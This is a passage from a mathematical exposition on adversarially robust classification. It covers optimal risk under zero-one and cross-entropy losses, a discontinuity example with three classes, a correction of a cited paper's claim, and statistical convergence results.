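For the zero-one loss, β(t) = 1 − t, and the penalty φ(s) is −s for s up to 1 and infinite above 1, which recovers the covering condition. For cross-entropy, β(t) = −log t and φ(s) = s log s − s. The best λ is then the sum of the displaced classes, and the attacker maximizes the conditional entropy, or average uncertainty, of the label given the displaced input. In the triangle with equal masses, the optimal cross-entropy is log 2 at ε = 1 and log 3 at ε = 1.1.

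Under cross-entropy loss, intermediate probabilities are necessary even with two classes. A deterministic classifier gives the true label probability 0 whenever it is wrong, so its cross-entropy is infinite if the attacker can fool it on any set of positive probability. In the earlier two-point example with masses 0.6 and 0.4, the optimal cross-entropy is only about 0.67. Deterministic and randomized classifiers therefore have the same optimal risk for two classes only under losses such as the zero-one loss.

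The 2025 formulas don't by themselves prove that an optimal classifier exists, because García Trillos and García Trillos assume that the classifier constructed from the dual solution is Borel. This assumption holds for finite data and for continuous costs, but it needs a separate proof when the budget is fixed and the data are general.

### Jumps in the optimal risk

The three-class example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, mentioned earlier, shows a jump in the optimal risk. It has equally likely points in the plane, with class 1 at (0, 1), class 2 at (1, 0) and class 3 at (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and ε = 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, so no classifier has risk below ⅔. If class 3 is shifted to (−1 − 1/n, 0), it is 2 + 1/n from each of the others, and the attacker can no longer move it and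 either of them to the same point. Only classes 1 and 2 still conflict, so the optimal risk is ⅓ for every n.

The paper also states that, before the shift, every optimal classifier gives each label probability ⅓ at the origin. This is incorrect, because the classifier that always predicts label 1 also has the optimal risk of ⅔. If a classifier gives labels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities a, b and c at the origin, it is optimal exactly when it gives label 1 probability at least a throughout the first ball, label 2 at least b throughout the second, and label 3 at least c throughout the third.

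The same classifier can be optimal before and after the shift, even though the optimal risk changes abruptly. One such deterministic classifier assigns class 1 to the closed ball around (0, 1), class 3 to all other points left of the vertical axis, and class 2 everywhere else. Its risk is ⅔ before the shift, when the attacker can fool it on classes 2 and 3, and ⅓ after the shift, when the attacker can fool it only on class 2. The example therefore shows that the optimal risk is discontinuous, but not that optimal classifiers must be unstable.

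If a sequence of distributions converges to μ, their optimal randomized risks may stay well below that of μ, but they cannot stay above it, because optimal attacks on the sequence have a subsequence that converges to an allowed attack on μ. A finite sample can therefore understate the optimal risk. In the example with three closed curves, two randomly drawn points have probability zero of being in conflict, so the optimal risk on a finite sample is almost surely 0, although it is ½ for the true distribution.

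To avoid such jumps, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* replaces the fixed budget with a smooth penalty such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. If the dual solution g is unique, the optimal penalized risk on n samples is approximately normally distributed around its expected value, with variance Var(g)/n. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation for 10,000 samples is at most about 0.005. This theorem doesn't measure the difference between the expected sample risk and the true risk. A second theorem centers the fluctuations on a population value, but for data with added random noise.

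The paper proves that g is unique for two classes with densities and connected supports, provided that the optimal attack leaves some data unpaired. With more classes, it assumes that g is unique. For any number of classes, the paper also bounds the excess risk of a classifier computed from samples, and this bound does not require g to be unique. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, if the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess penalized risk is at most of order n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many samples.
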